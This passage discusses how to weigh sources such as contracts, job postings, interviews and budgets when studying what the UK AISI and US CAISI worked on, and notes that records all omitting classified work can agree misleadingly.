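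AISI's contracts from 2024 suggest it focused on dangerous capabilities, although in its launch text it promised work on bias and misinformation. The contracts are more reliable evidence of what AISI paid others to do, but job postings from the same year deserve more weight on what its own staff did and could overturn a conclusion based on contracts alone.

Papers written before a decision are the best evidence of the motives behind it, followed by interviews with people who took part. Interviews are the best way to learn which projects stopped. A public announcement is good evidence of when a policy became official and of what ministers wanted people to think.

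Records can also mislead when they agree. CAISI's budget, job postings and contracts all omit classified work, so all three would show a fall in threat work if the testing moved to the NSA. Their agreement would therefore not amount to three independent confirmations. A researcher would also need a source that could reveal a transfer, such as a former employee who could say, without disclosing secrets, whether colleagues had moved to another agency.
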